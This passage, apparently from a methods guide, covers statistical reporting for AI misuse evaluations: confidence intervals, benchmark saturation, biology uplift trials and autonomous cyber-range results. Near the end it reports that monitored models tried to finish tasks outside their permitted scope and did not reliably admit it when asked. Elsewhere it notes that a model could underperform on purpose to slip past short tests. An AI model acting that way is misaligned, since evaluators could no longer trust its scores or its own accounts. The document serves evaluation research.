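STREAM's own sample text appears to make the mistake of reporting an interval that covers only the variation between runs. It gives a mean of 47.3% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points and a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5%. Dividing 8.2 by the square root of 10 gives a standard error of 2.6 points and an interval of about 5 points either side of the mean, almost exactly the one reported. If the benchmark had 48 questions, as in another of the sample texts, the choice of questions could add uncertainty of up to 14 points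 either side. A report should therefore state which sources of variation its interval includes, although STREAM does not explicitly require this.

In the hypothetical example described earlier, the release committee planned to repeat the test if the result was too close to the threshold. The repeat test should use new questions.

Reruns are still worth doing because they show how reliably a model succeeds and, if spread out, can reveal changes over time. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports regular reruns of a 542-prompt test of biology refusals. Most models' results barely changed between early October and early November, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to 57%. Ten runs on a single afternoon would have missed this change, so an evaluation report should give the dates of its runs.

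### Comparing two scores

Evaluators can compare two models more precisely by giving them the same test and comparing their answers question by question, because both models then face the same easy and hard questions. Suppose a new model gets 63 of 100 questions right and an old one gets 55. If they took separate tests, the interval for the 8-point difference would run from about −6 to 22 points, so the new model might be no better. If they took the same test, and only the new model was right on nine questions and only the old model on one, the interval would be about 2 to 14 points, which is reasonable evidence of an improvement.

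Small differences between scores need uncertainty intervals. GPT-6.2 Astra's first variant beat GPT-6 Astra by about three points on SecureBio's 322-question virology test. By the simple formula, each score's interval extends about 5 points either side, so the two averages alone aren't enough to tell whether the newer model is better at virology.

Comparing intervals by eye can also hide a real difference. In STREAM's sample texts, the model's interval ends at 52.5% and the experts' begins at 51.7%, so they overlap slightly. An interval for the difference, calculated from the same figures, runs from about 3 to 26 percentage points, so the experts probably did better on those particular questions despite the overlap.

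### Saturation and the RAND study of biology benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer distinguish between the models that evaluators want to compare. Top scores are usually close to 100% at that point, but *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation problems, rejects any fixed score as the definition. Faulty questions can keep the best models' scores at 85%, and a test that is useless for comparing leading models may still distinguish between small ones. Akhtar and Reuel (2026), who studied saturation across benchmarks, also link a benchmark's value to how well it distinguishes between models.

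Models can quickly reach the maximum score on a cybersecurity benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and that its successor scored 100%. OpenAI added two new benchmarks, partly because the model might have encountered those flaws in training. The choice of test can also make the same improvement look small or large. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that the same two models scored 94% and 100% on simulated network attacks, but 27% and 59% on a harder set of long scenarios.

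Item response theory is a way to find out which questions still separate models. Educational testers developed it for exams. As Ai2, a research institute, explains, some questions are harder than others, and some are better at distinguishing strong performers from weak ones. The method estimates these properties and each test-taker's ability together, from the full record of who got what right. A common version is:

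chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates abilities on either side of that difficulty. Two hypothetical models with abilities of 2 and 3 would both succeed more than 99% of the time on an easy question (b = −2, a = 1.5), so their scores on it would barely help show which is better. On a harder question (b = 2.5, a = 1.5), they would succeed 32% and 68% of the time.

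*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, RAND, 6 August 2026) examines what can be learned about new AI capabilities from dual-use biology benchmark data. The study applied item response theory to the data and used a taxonomy to interpret the tasks. It found that many tasks are no longer informative, but that a "discriminating frontier" of tasks still separates models. Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that are, in theory, relevant to real-world risks.

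An overall average can hide large gains on the hardest tasks. In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 tasks, every recent model solves the same 80. Of the remaining 20, the older of two recent models solves 5 and the newer solves 12. The average rises from 85% to 92%, while the success rate on those 20 harder tasks rises from 25% to 60%. Reports should therefore give results by difficulty as well as the overall average.

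Gains are concentrated in difficult tasks partly because models can't improve on tasks they already solve. The more important finding is that the difficult tasks may be relevant to risk, though that depends on the theory behind the taxonomy. Item response theory can identify questions that separate stronger models from weaker ones, but it can't show whether a terrorist would need the answers.

The method can also reduce the number of questions a test needs. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues fitted it to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models, and report that 1–3% of the more than 5,000 questions were enough to predict models' performance. A short test depends on new models behaving like the old ones. A model with an unusual skill, or one deliberately underperforming, might not, so evaluators who use a short test should sometimes run the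 full one as a check.

A saturated test still has uses. If a new model fails questions that similar models answer easily, the evaluators probably have a broken scaffold, an unnoticed filter or a model damaged by further training. The test can also help rule out a capability in a much smaller model, and it can confirm that a leading model has at least the basic knowledge the test covers. But it can't show that the latest model is no more dangerous than the last. If both score 98%, the report should call the test saturated and base the comparison on harder tasks. But those tasks don't show how much a model helps someone at a laboratory bench, which Roberts-Gaal, Righetti and Torres (2026) investigated in a trial with novices.

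## Specifying the people studied and the quantity estimated

In an uplift study, "the AI helped" can mean that more people finished the work, that they finished it sooner, or that they got further before they failed. It can refer to everyone who had access to the AI or only to the people who used it. These quantities can differ in size and even in direction, so a report should state its estimand, the exact quantity the study set out to estimate, before any results.

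Researchers who run drug trials define estimands with an international guideline called ICH E9(R1). For an uplift study, it amounts to six decisions:

- Population: the people the result is about.
- Treatment: which model versions they can use, with which safeguards, how much training and for how long.
- Comparison: what the other group has instead, such as internet search with AI tools blocked. The guideline treats this as part of the treatment, but it is easier to check if it has its own line.
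- Outcome: what counts as success, and by when.
- Intercurrent events: how the analysis treats things that happen after the study starts and affect the result or its meaning, such as a participant dropping out or never opening the AI.
- Summary measure: how the researchers reduce the two groups' outcomes to one number, such as a difference in success rates.

A small change in how success is defined can change the estimated benefit of AI. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no experience of laboratory biology. Participants had to insert a ring of DNA into harmless bacteria and get them to produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Five people had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt,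 three people in the AI group and one in the internet-only group completed the procedure. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. If success means that a mass spectrometer detected proinsulin at the end, the totals were three and two. The AI group's lead is therefore 40 percentage points by the first definition and 20 by the other two.

Dropout can also distort results. Suppose a study starts with 100 people in each group, and 24 in each succeed. Twenty people leave the AI group early, and 40 leave the internet group. Counting everyone gives a success rate of 24% in both groups. Counting only those who stayed gives 30% with AI and 40% without, so the AI appears to hinder people. If the people who left were mostly struggling, the internet group's rate is higher because it lost more of its weaker participants.

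Under a "treatment policy" strategy, researchers avoid this by counting each person's outcome in their original group, whatever happened afterwards. Under a "hypothetical" strategy, they estimate what would have happened if nobody had dropped out, which requires assumptions they can't fully check.

Some participants given access to the AI hardly use it, so *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper with 33 guidelines for these studies, recommends tracking actual use. The main analysis should keep everyone in their original group, and a secondary one should estimate the effect on people who use the AI when they have it. In the simplest case, that effect is the overall difference between the groups divided by the share of the AI group who used it. If access adds 6 percentage points and 75% of the AI group used it, the effect on users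 is 8 points. This assumes that nobody in the other group used AI and that access made no difference to those who didn't use it. The 6-point estimate is the relevant one for deciding who should have access, while the 8-point estimate is probably closer to what a determined attacker would gain, since someone who goes to the trouble of getting a model will use it.

### Differences and ratios

If p₁ is the proportion of people who succeed with AI and p₀ is the proportion who succeed without it, evaluators can write uplift in two ways:

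difference = p₁ − p₀

ratio = p₁/p₀

Some researchers report an odds ratio instead. The odds of success are p/(1 − p), and the odds ratio divides the odds with AI by the odds without it. The table applies all three measures to two invented tasks.

| | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | 1% | 4% | 3 points | 4 | 4.1 |
| Easier task | 50% | 80% | 30 points | 1.6 | 4 |

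The AI's effect is larger on the hard task when measured as a ratio of success rates, but ten times as large on the easier task when measured as a difference. The odds ratio is about the same for both tasks. It is close to the ratio of success rates when success is rare and much larger when success is common, so reading "an odds ratio of 4" as "four times as likely" would be nearly right for the hard task and badly wrong for the easier one.

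The difference is better for estimating how many more people would succeed. If 1,000 people tried each task, the AI would add 30 successes on the hard one and 300 on the easier one. But the ratio measures how much the AI changes an existing threat. If the hard task were making a pandemic virus, a rise from 10 successes to 40 would be more frightening than the 300 added successes on the easier task.

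A threshold based on only one of these measures can miss increases that another would show. In McCaslin and colleagues' hypothetical rule, one warning sign is that novices' success rate rises by at least 30 percentage points. A model that raised success from 1% to 20% would not meet that threshold, and no model could meet it if more than 70% of novices already succeeded without help. Ratios are unstable when p₀ is small and undefined when nobody in the comparison group succeeds. If a report gives the number of successes and the number of people in each group, readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

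### The people recruited and the people of concern

Misuse studies recruit students and professionals as stand-ins for real attackers, who have different motives, incentives and constraints. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners who had run uplift studies or were running one, and several raised this problem. A student paid by the hour may give up on a task that a committed attacker would keep trying for a year, so a study can underestimate what attackers could do. It can also overestimate this, because students at good universities may learn laboratory work faster than most people who would want to misuse it.

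*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers define the target population separately from the sample, describe both by subject expertise and skill with AI, and say where readers should not generalize the findings. Misuse studies should also report whether participants worked alone or together. Romero-Severson and colleagues kept their participants apart because they had lone actors in mind. The hypothetical threat in STREAM is a small group, whose members could divide the work and correct each other's mistakes. A study of isolated individuals might understate what such a group could do.

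### The Active Site trial

The most informative public test of novices in a laboratory comes from the research organisation Active Site. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* as the largest and longest randomised trial of its type as of February 2026. It ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and its 153 participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions.

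Recruits could have no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. They were not typical members of the public. Most were undergraduates, half came from biological fields, and their average score on a test of nonverbal reasoning was about 115, compared with a norm of 100. Higher scorers were more likely to succeed at growing cells.

Participants were randomly assigned, 77 to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. Before they knew their group, everyone had four hours of training in using language models. The AI group could then use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers off. At the start these models included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the end. The internet group could search, watch videos and read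 forums, but firewalls blocked AI tools and nobody could ask other people for help.

The five tasks were measuring small volumes with a pipette, growing human cells (cell culture), assembling two pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a virus and measuring RNA. Cell culture, cloning and virus production formed the core sequence, which represented building a virus from its genetic code. The researchers used a harmless virus and kept the tasks biologically separate, so that completing one didn't supply the materials for the next. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, though they could try as often as they liked.

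The primary estimand, written out in full, is:

> The population is adults with little laboratory experience who could attend for eight weeks. The quantity estimated is the proportion who complete all three core tasks with access to the internet and the leading AI models of summer 2025, minus the proportion who complete them with the internet alone. Everyone is counted in their original group, whether or not they dropped out or broke the rules.

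The last clause affected the count. Twenty-five people left early or missed too many sessions, but they stayed in the main analysis, and any tasks they had completed still counted. According to the reported figures, two of these people in each group had already succeeded at cell culture.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it. The table gives this result and the results for the separate tasks. Some of the percentages are derived from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues report.

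| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (primary) | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 |
| Pipetting | 81.8% | 77.6% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 |
| Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 |
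| RNA measurement | 10.4% | 6.6% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but the interval for every difference includes zero. Cell culture came closest to a clear benefit. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% succeeded at it with AI and 62.5% without, a statistically significant difference by the trial's threshold (P = 0.025). This comparison estimates a different quantity because it covers only people who kept attending, and it was one of several secondary results not corrected for multiple comparisons. It is suggestive evidence that AI helped people grow cells.

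Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Given the model and its starting assumptions, the true ratio has a 95% probability of lying in that range and about an 86% probability of being above 1. The model's ratio for the core sequence is 1.32, higher than the raw ratio of 0.79, because the estimate also uses results from the tasks on which the AI group did better. Pooling is a sensible way to use sparse data, but this analysis deserves less weight than the primary result because the researchers chose it after seeing the data.

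The AI group also got further before failing. The researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group completed each step except the final step of cloning. In the chat logs, the models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which may explain the exception. People with AI asked for cloning materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

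The paper also discloses several changes of plan. The researchers cut the amount of virus needed for success to a fifth of the original amount because they had supplied too little DNA, and replaced their planned statistical test because successes were so rare. They made both changes before they knew who was in which group, so they probably didn't choose them to favour a result. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, whose members built the models in the trial. The Forum had a representative on the advisory board and was consulted on the design but had no authority over it.

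### What the result rules out

Readers can check the interval for the primary result themselves. The standard error of a difference between two proportions is:

standard error = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀)

where n₁ and n₀ are the sizes of the groups. For 4 out of 77 and 5 out of 76, this is √(0.052 × 0.948/77 + 0.066 × 0.934/76), or about 3.8 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of −1.4 gives an interval from about −9 to +6 points. The formula is rough with so few successes, and the method that Hong and colleagues used, which copes better with rare outcomes, gives −9.9 to +6.9. Just two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

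The trial still rules out a large effect on this outcome. The researchers had planned for a rise from 18.8% to 40.4% (22 points), and a panel of subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted one from 12% to 27% (15 points). Both increases are well outside the interval.

The data do not rule out a doubling. An increase from 6.6% to 13.2% would add 6.6 points, which is just inside the interval for the difference, and the interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. A report should give both the difference and the ratio, because the same data look reassuring as a difference ("at most about 7 points") and much less so as a ratio ("possibly more than double").

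The trial was too small to settle the matter because so few people succeeded. The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)]/(p₁ − p₀)²

where z₁ is 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level and z₂ is 1.282 for a 90% chance of detecting the effect. The planned rise from 18.8% to 40.4% needs about 75 people in each group. A doubling from 6.6% needs about 350.

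"No significant difference" therefore summarizes the finding poorly. It is better to decide in advance on the smallest uplift that would matter, then check whether the whole interval lies below it. The trial would rule out an uplift of 10 percentage points but not one of 5. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends considering a formal version of this method, called equivalence testing, when researchers expect little or no effect.

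The estimand also limits how widely the result applies. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to buy materials or hide what they were doing. They did the steps separately, and the cloning task was simpler than real cloning. Any of these conditions could make the trial's success rates higher than a real novice's, but it is hard to say whether they would widen or narrow the difference between the groups. The result is also specific to models from mid-2025 and to people with a few hours' training in using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate.

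### A study with computer-based tasks

In the same month, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported a much larger effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Their headline figure, the fourfold gain in accuracy described earlier, is an odds ratio of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a difference of about 12 percentage points, and the ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.5.

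The study's 57 participants did very different work. Ten people, mostly from non-scientific backgrounds, answered 206 written and multiple-choice questions between them, alternating between AI and internet-only conditions. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one long coding task, either with AI or without. On SecureBio's virology test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it. On its human pathogens test, they scored 41.3% with AI and 10.4% without it.

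Comparing each person with themselves is useful in a small study because it removes differences in ability between the groups. But it can't make ten people representative of novices in general, even if each of them answers many questions.

The table sets out the two estimands.

| Attribute | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 153 laboratory novices, mostly undergraduates, with four hours of AI training | 57 biology novices, some with experience of testing language models or writing prompts |
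| Treatment | Several leading models for eight weeks, with safety classifiers off | Several leading models for up to 13 hours per task |
| Comparison | Internet with AI tools blocked | Internet without AI tools |
| Outcome | Completing three physical tasks | Scores on questions and coding tasks |
| Dropout and rule-breaking | Everyone stays in their original group | The platform tracked AI use, but not use elsewhere |
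| Summary measure | Difference and ratio of success rates | Odds ratio across all tasks |

The difference in outcomes measured is more likely to explain the gap than the models, which were largely of the same generation. Someone answering a multiple-choice question can succeed by copying a correct answer, and the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. Someone growing cells also has to keep them free of contamination and notice when they look unhealthy. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits the idea that demonstrations teach these skills better than text does.

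The two primary outcomes also differ in how much partial success counts. In the Active Site trial, a participant who grew cells and produced a virus but failed at cloning counted as a failure, and fewer than one in five participants in each group succeeded at cloning. Zhang and colleagues scored each question separately.

One result from the computer-based study suggests that the comparison may matter too. On a long virology design task, the researchers gave all participants the key scientific paper, and the advantage of having AI disappeared. Scores were 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the paper gave participants the method they would otherwise have used AI to find. The evidence is weak, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help.

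Skill with AI is another possible explanation. Comparing two studies that differ in so many ways cannot confirm any of these explanations. A better test would have the same people, using the same models, answer questions about a procedure and also carry it out.

Two other claims in the computer-based study depend on how the researchers defined them. They report that novices with AI beat experts on three of four tests, but the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question on tests where novices had up to 90. They also say that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards, but this figure counts participants who gave no indication of difficulty. That would include people whose models never refused and people who didn't think to mention a refusal.

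### Models, baselines and users that change during a study

The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 could not assume that an AI model would stay the same throughout a study, as drug researchers usually can with a pill. One, who worked on a cybersecurity study, said that a model had begun to refuse many more requests after an update, and that the team could no longer get the earlier version. A three-month study might therefore compare people who had used different versions of a model under the same name.

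The damage to a study depends on who receives the update. If everyone in the AI group gets it on the same day, the comparison with the other group is still fair, but the study estimates the effect of a changing set of models. Active Site's trial is an example. If some participants finish before the update and others start after it, differences between them may come from the model. The practitioners wanted developers to guarantee access to fixed versions throughout a study. Where that isn't possible, a report should give the date of each change and how much participants used each version.

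The comparison group is also changing. Search engines now include AI answers, so Zhang and colleagues had to tell their internet-only participants to use a search tab without them. A group barred from using AI is becoming less representative of normal life, and its members can easily break the rules. In the Active Site trial, four people in the internet group admitted to occasional AI use, and excluding them didn't change the conclusions. Practitioners suggested offering an amnesty at the end of a study, so that people can admit to cheating without losing their pay.

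Paskov and colleagues distinguish this comparison group from a baseline, a fixed reference point for judging results across studies and over time. The distinction matters because developers define their thresholds against past baselines. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic uses the AI models of 2023 for its threshold for new weapons. A trial whose comparison group uses the internet of 2025 doesn't measure uplift over either baseline. The researchers should say so in their report and explain how they think uplift over the relevant baseline would differ.

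Participants' skill with AI also changes over time. One practitioner expected little uplift in someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it. Researchers can measure AI skill before the study, balance it between the groups, or train everyone. These steps don't show how people will perform in two years. Another practitioner complained that readers often confuse how well people use AI now with how well they will use it some years after a model's release, which is what a safety decision usually depends on.

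In the Active Site trial, neither heavier AI use nor uploading more images predicted success at cell culture. This is a reason not to assume that more use means more benefit, but it doesn't show that skill is unimportant, because struggling participants may ask more questions.

The sample of practitioners was small and mostly American, and only one worked for an AI company. Even so, developers can easily act on one practitioner's complaint that model reports often leave out whether participants had a day or a week, and whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned something in detail.

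### Novices or experts?

Evaluators have good reason to study novices. OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds for known weapons concern people with basic technical backgrounds, who far outnumber trained virologists. If AI gave novices the practical skill they lack, the number of people able to cause serious harm could rise sharply.

One reason to study experts is that they may gain more from AI than novices do. Hong and colleagues point out that trained researchers can spot a wrong answer, ask a precise follow-up question and fit a suggestion into work they already understand. A novice may do none of these. This could explain why AI has sped up some trained scientists' work while making little difference to novices in the laboratory. If so, a reassuring result from novices is almost no evidence of how much AI would help the well-resourced expert team in Anthropic's other threshold.

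The researchers who ran the trial found no sign that prior biology experience changed the effect of AI on cell culture work. But nearly all their participants had very little experience, so the trial could not have shown how AI affects experts.

Experts are harder to study because they are expensive, few can spare eight weeks, and they may succeed at a standard task so often that AI can't improve their results. Evaluators would need harder tasks and might have to measure time or quality instead of success. Romero-Severson and colleagues favour tasks that very few people can complete without AI, so that any improvement is visible. In the Active Site trial, hardly anyone in either group finished, which illustrates the risk of making tasks too hard.

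A developer that has to rule out threats from both novices and expert teams must study each group or say that it has tested only one. It should also consider people between these groups, who have some scientific training but lack the particular skill the threat requires, such as chemists who have never grown a virus. They are easier to recruit than leading virologists and may be better than novices at recognising bad advice.

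"Novice" is also too vague to use on its own. Someone can be new to biology and very good at using AI, or the reverse. The report should describe participants' experience in both areas and how the researchers measured it.

### Testing hypotheses or describing behaviour?

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should record in detail what people do at each stage, including the number and type of their mistakes, instead of testing hypotheses. People vary too much in aptitude and motivation, they say, and the studies will usually be too small for statistical tests to have much chance of finding an effect. Detailed records could show developers where to intervene. In early sessions, for example, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button that their equipment did not have. Romero-Severson and colleagues therefore suggest that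 refusing to give instructions for specific laboratory equipment might be a useful safeguard.

A statistical test of the study's results would have been uninformative. Three of five people succeeded on the first attempt with AI, compared with one of five without it. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the AI group's favour about 26% of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the success rates harder to interpret.

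*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* takes nearly the opposite position. It recommends that researchers name one primary outcome in advance, calculate the sample size they need, and treat a new claim about AI's effects as well supported only if P is below 0.005, rather than the usual 0.05. Its reasons are that early studies set precedents and that researchers have many chances to pick the analysis that gives an interesting answer. It acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines as a whole improves research.

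To meet that standard with a two-sided test at 0.005, Active Site would have needed about 140 people in each group to detect the effect it planned for, and about 680 in each to detect a doubling from 6.6%. Few organisations could run an eight-week laboratory study with more than 1,300 people, and the models would be out of date before it finished.

Romero-Severson and colleagues also say that nobody currently uses uplift studies for a simple go or no-go decision. This is doubtful, because Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's uplift trials contributed to its decision to apply stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 in 2025. A company choosing between two levels of protection needs an estimate of the effect and its uncertainty, which a description of people's mistakes can't provide.

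Sample size is also a problem for descriptive studies. For a threat actor with a 1% chance of giving up after a failure, Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest about 100 people in the AI group, so that researchers can detect successes that happen about 1% of the time. But 100 people give only a 63% chance of seeing at least one such success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A 95% chance would require about 300 people.

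One study can use both approaches. Active Site registered its primary outcome in advance and also kept chat logs, search histories and a record of each step. The primary result puts an upper limit on the effect on finished work, while the logs show that wrong DNA sequences held people back. The finding about sequences matters when judging a newer model, because a model that is better at designing them could remove that obstacle. A report should label this finding as exploratory and, before the next study, restate it as a prediction that the data could contradict.

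## Reporting evaluations of cyber misuse

A model can break into a computer by itself, so evaluators can give it a simulated company network and a goal, then see whether it completes the attack. This is closer to the real harm than a virology test, in which the model answers questions but can't do the laboratory work for a novice.

Readers of an uplift study need to ask whether its participants resemble likely attackers. When the model works alone, the sample is a set of targets, so readers need to ask instead whether those targets resemble the networks that attackers would choose. Somebody still has to start the attack, pay for it and get past the safeguards, but that person needs to learn much less about hacking if the model can complete the attack alone.

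The simplest practical tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must exploit a weakness in one system to retrieve hidden text, called the flag. A cyber range is a simulated network where the model must link many steps and recover from mistakes. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute moved to its own ranges because the public challenges it had been using were unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing defensive monitoring. The Frontier Model Forum adds that models may have seen published solutions in training. Evaluators also tell the model exactly what to look for, while a real attacker often has to work that out.

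### The Last Ones and Zero Energy

UK AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. The Decoder reports that the network has four subnets (separate sections) and about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

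A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. If the two checkpoints were equally good, the newer one would still do better by at least this much about 18% of the time by chance. The stronger evidence of improvement is that the newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a second range that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

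Zero Energy, which UK AISI reported on in December, is much harder. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route in. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, both with their cyber safeguards off. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

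In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50. Reporting only that run would understate the attack's typical time and cost by about two-thirds.

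Twelve successes in twelve attempts suggest, by the 3/n rule for perfect scores, that the model's true success rate on Zero Energy is at least about 75%. But every run attacked the same network, so the sample size is one for estimating how the model would do against other networks. This matters because results can differ between networks. The Decoder reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, yet it failed every attempt at Zero Energy.

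The two ranges also differed in their conditions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several things that Zero Energy left out.

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Route to the goal | Planted by the designers | None planted |
| Starting access | Inside the network | No login details, but a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than intended |
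| Defenders | None, and no penalty for setting off alarms | Automated controls, but no team watching or responding |
| Other differences from a real company | Few of the usual defensive tools | Smaller than most corporate networks, with no cloud systems or real users |

### What to state about the targets and conditions

Evaluators should explain how they chose the targets and who judged their difficulty. Irregular, which worked with OpenAI, tested GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges that use real software and hardware with no planted flaws. The model solved 86, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular had sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty, but the predictions didn't match the results very well. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither solved any in the top tier, "Elite".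 A reader who saw only that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges would probably assume it did better on the medium ones.

The report should also state when each flaw became public and when the model's training data ended. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench fell to 39.0% when OpenAI rebuilt the test with flaws from the previous three months. Training on the older flaws could explain the drop, but the newer ones may also be harder. Evaluators could check by testing an older model whose training ended before either set became public. If that model also did much worse on the newer flaws, the drop would more likely be due to difficulty.

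Leaving out defenders probably makes an attack easier, and it means the test doesn't measure how well a model evades detection, a skill in which models may be improving more slowly. In Irregular's narrower tests, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on finding and exploiting flaws but only 52% on evading detection, where GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 51%. Even if nobody responds to alarms, evaluators can record when each run set one off, so that readers can see whether a security team would have been warned at step 3 or only at step 30.

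The access a model starts with determines which part of an attack the test covers. The Last Ones begins after the attacker has got into the network, so it can't show whether a model could get in. The setup error in Zero Energy had a similar effect, and UK AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version. Disclosing the error was right, because readers would otherwise take the result as evidence that the models had broken in from outside.

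Hints from evaluators can make two similar-looking results impossible to compare. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes tests on ten practice machines. The evaluators told the models which types of weakness were present and which intermediate steps to complete. If a model failed a step, they gave it the result of that step and let it try the next one. None of the four models fully compromised a machine, but on average they completed between 41% and 54% of the steps. Completing half the steps of The Last Ones without such help would be much harder.

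A model can fail a task only because the time or token limit is too low. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt at The Last Ones, a cyber range, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit. AISI later reported that no model it had tested by July completed the range with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, no model would have completed it.

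The effect is smaller on short tasks but still matters. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by about the same amount, so each further gain of that size takes about twice as many extra tokens as the last.

Meta justified its limit of 15 minutes per attempt by observing that successful attempts usually ended well before then. That is the right kind of justification, but it applies only to the models Meta tested. The same limit would have ended every GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy within the first few percent of the time it needed.

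Finally, the report has to define success and explain how the evaluators checked it. UK AISI reported in July that every model it monitored for cheating tried to complete tasks by going outside their permitted scope. The Decoder gives rates ranging from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Models didn't reliably admit it when asked, so evaluators need to monitor the runs. They should list the forbidden shortcuts, say how they looked for them, and state whether the score includes runs that used one.

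Scores for the same model can also change between publications. In April, UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview scored 73% on expert-level tasks, while Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* cites 68.6% from a later AISI comparison. A different set of tasks, a different checkpoint or chance could explain the gap. An evaluator who publishes a revised figure should give the reason next to it.

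### Three figures from the same runs

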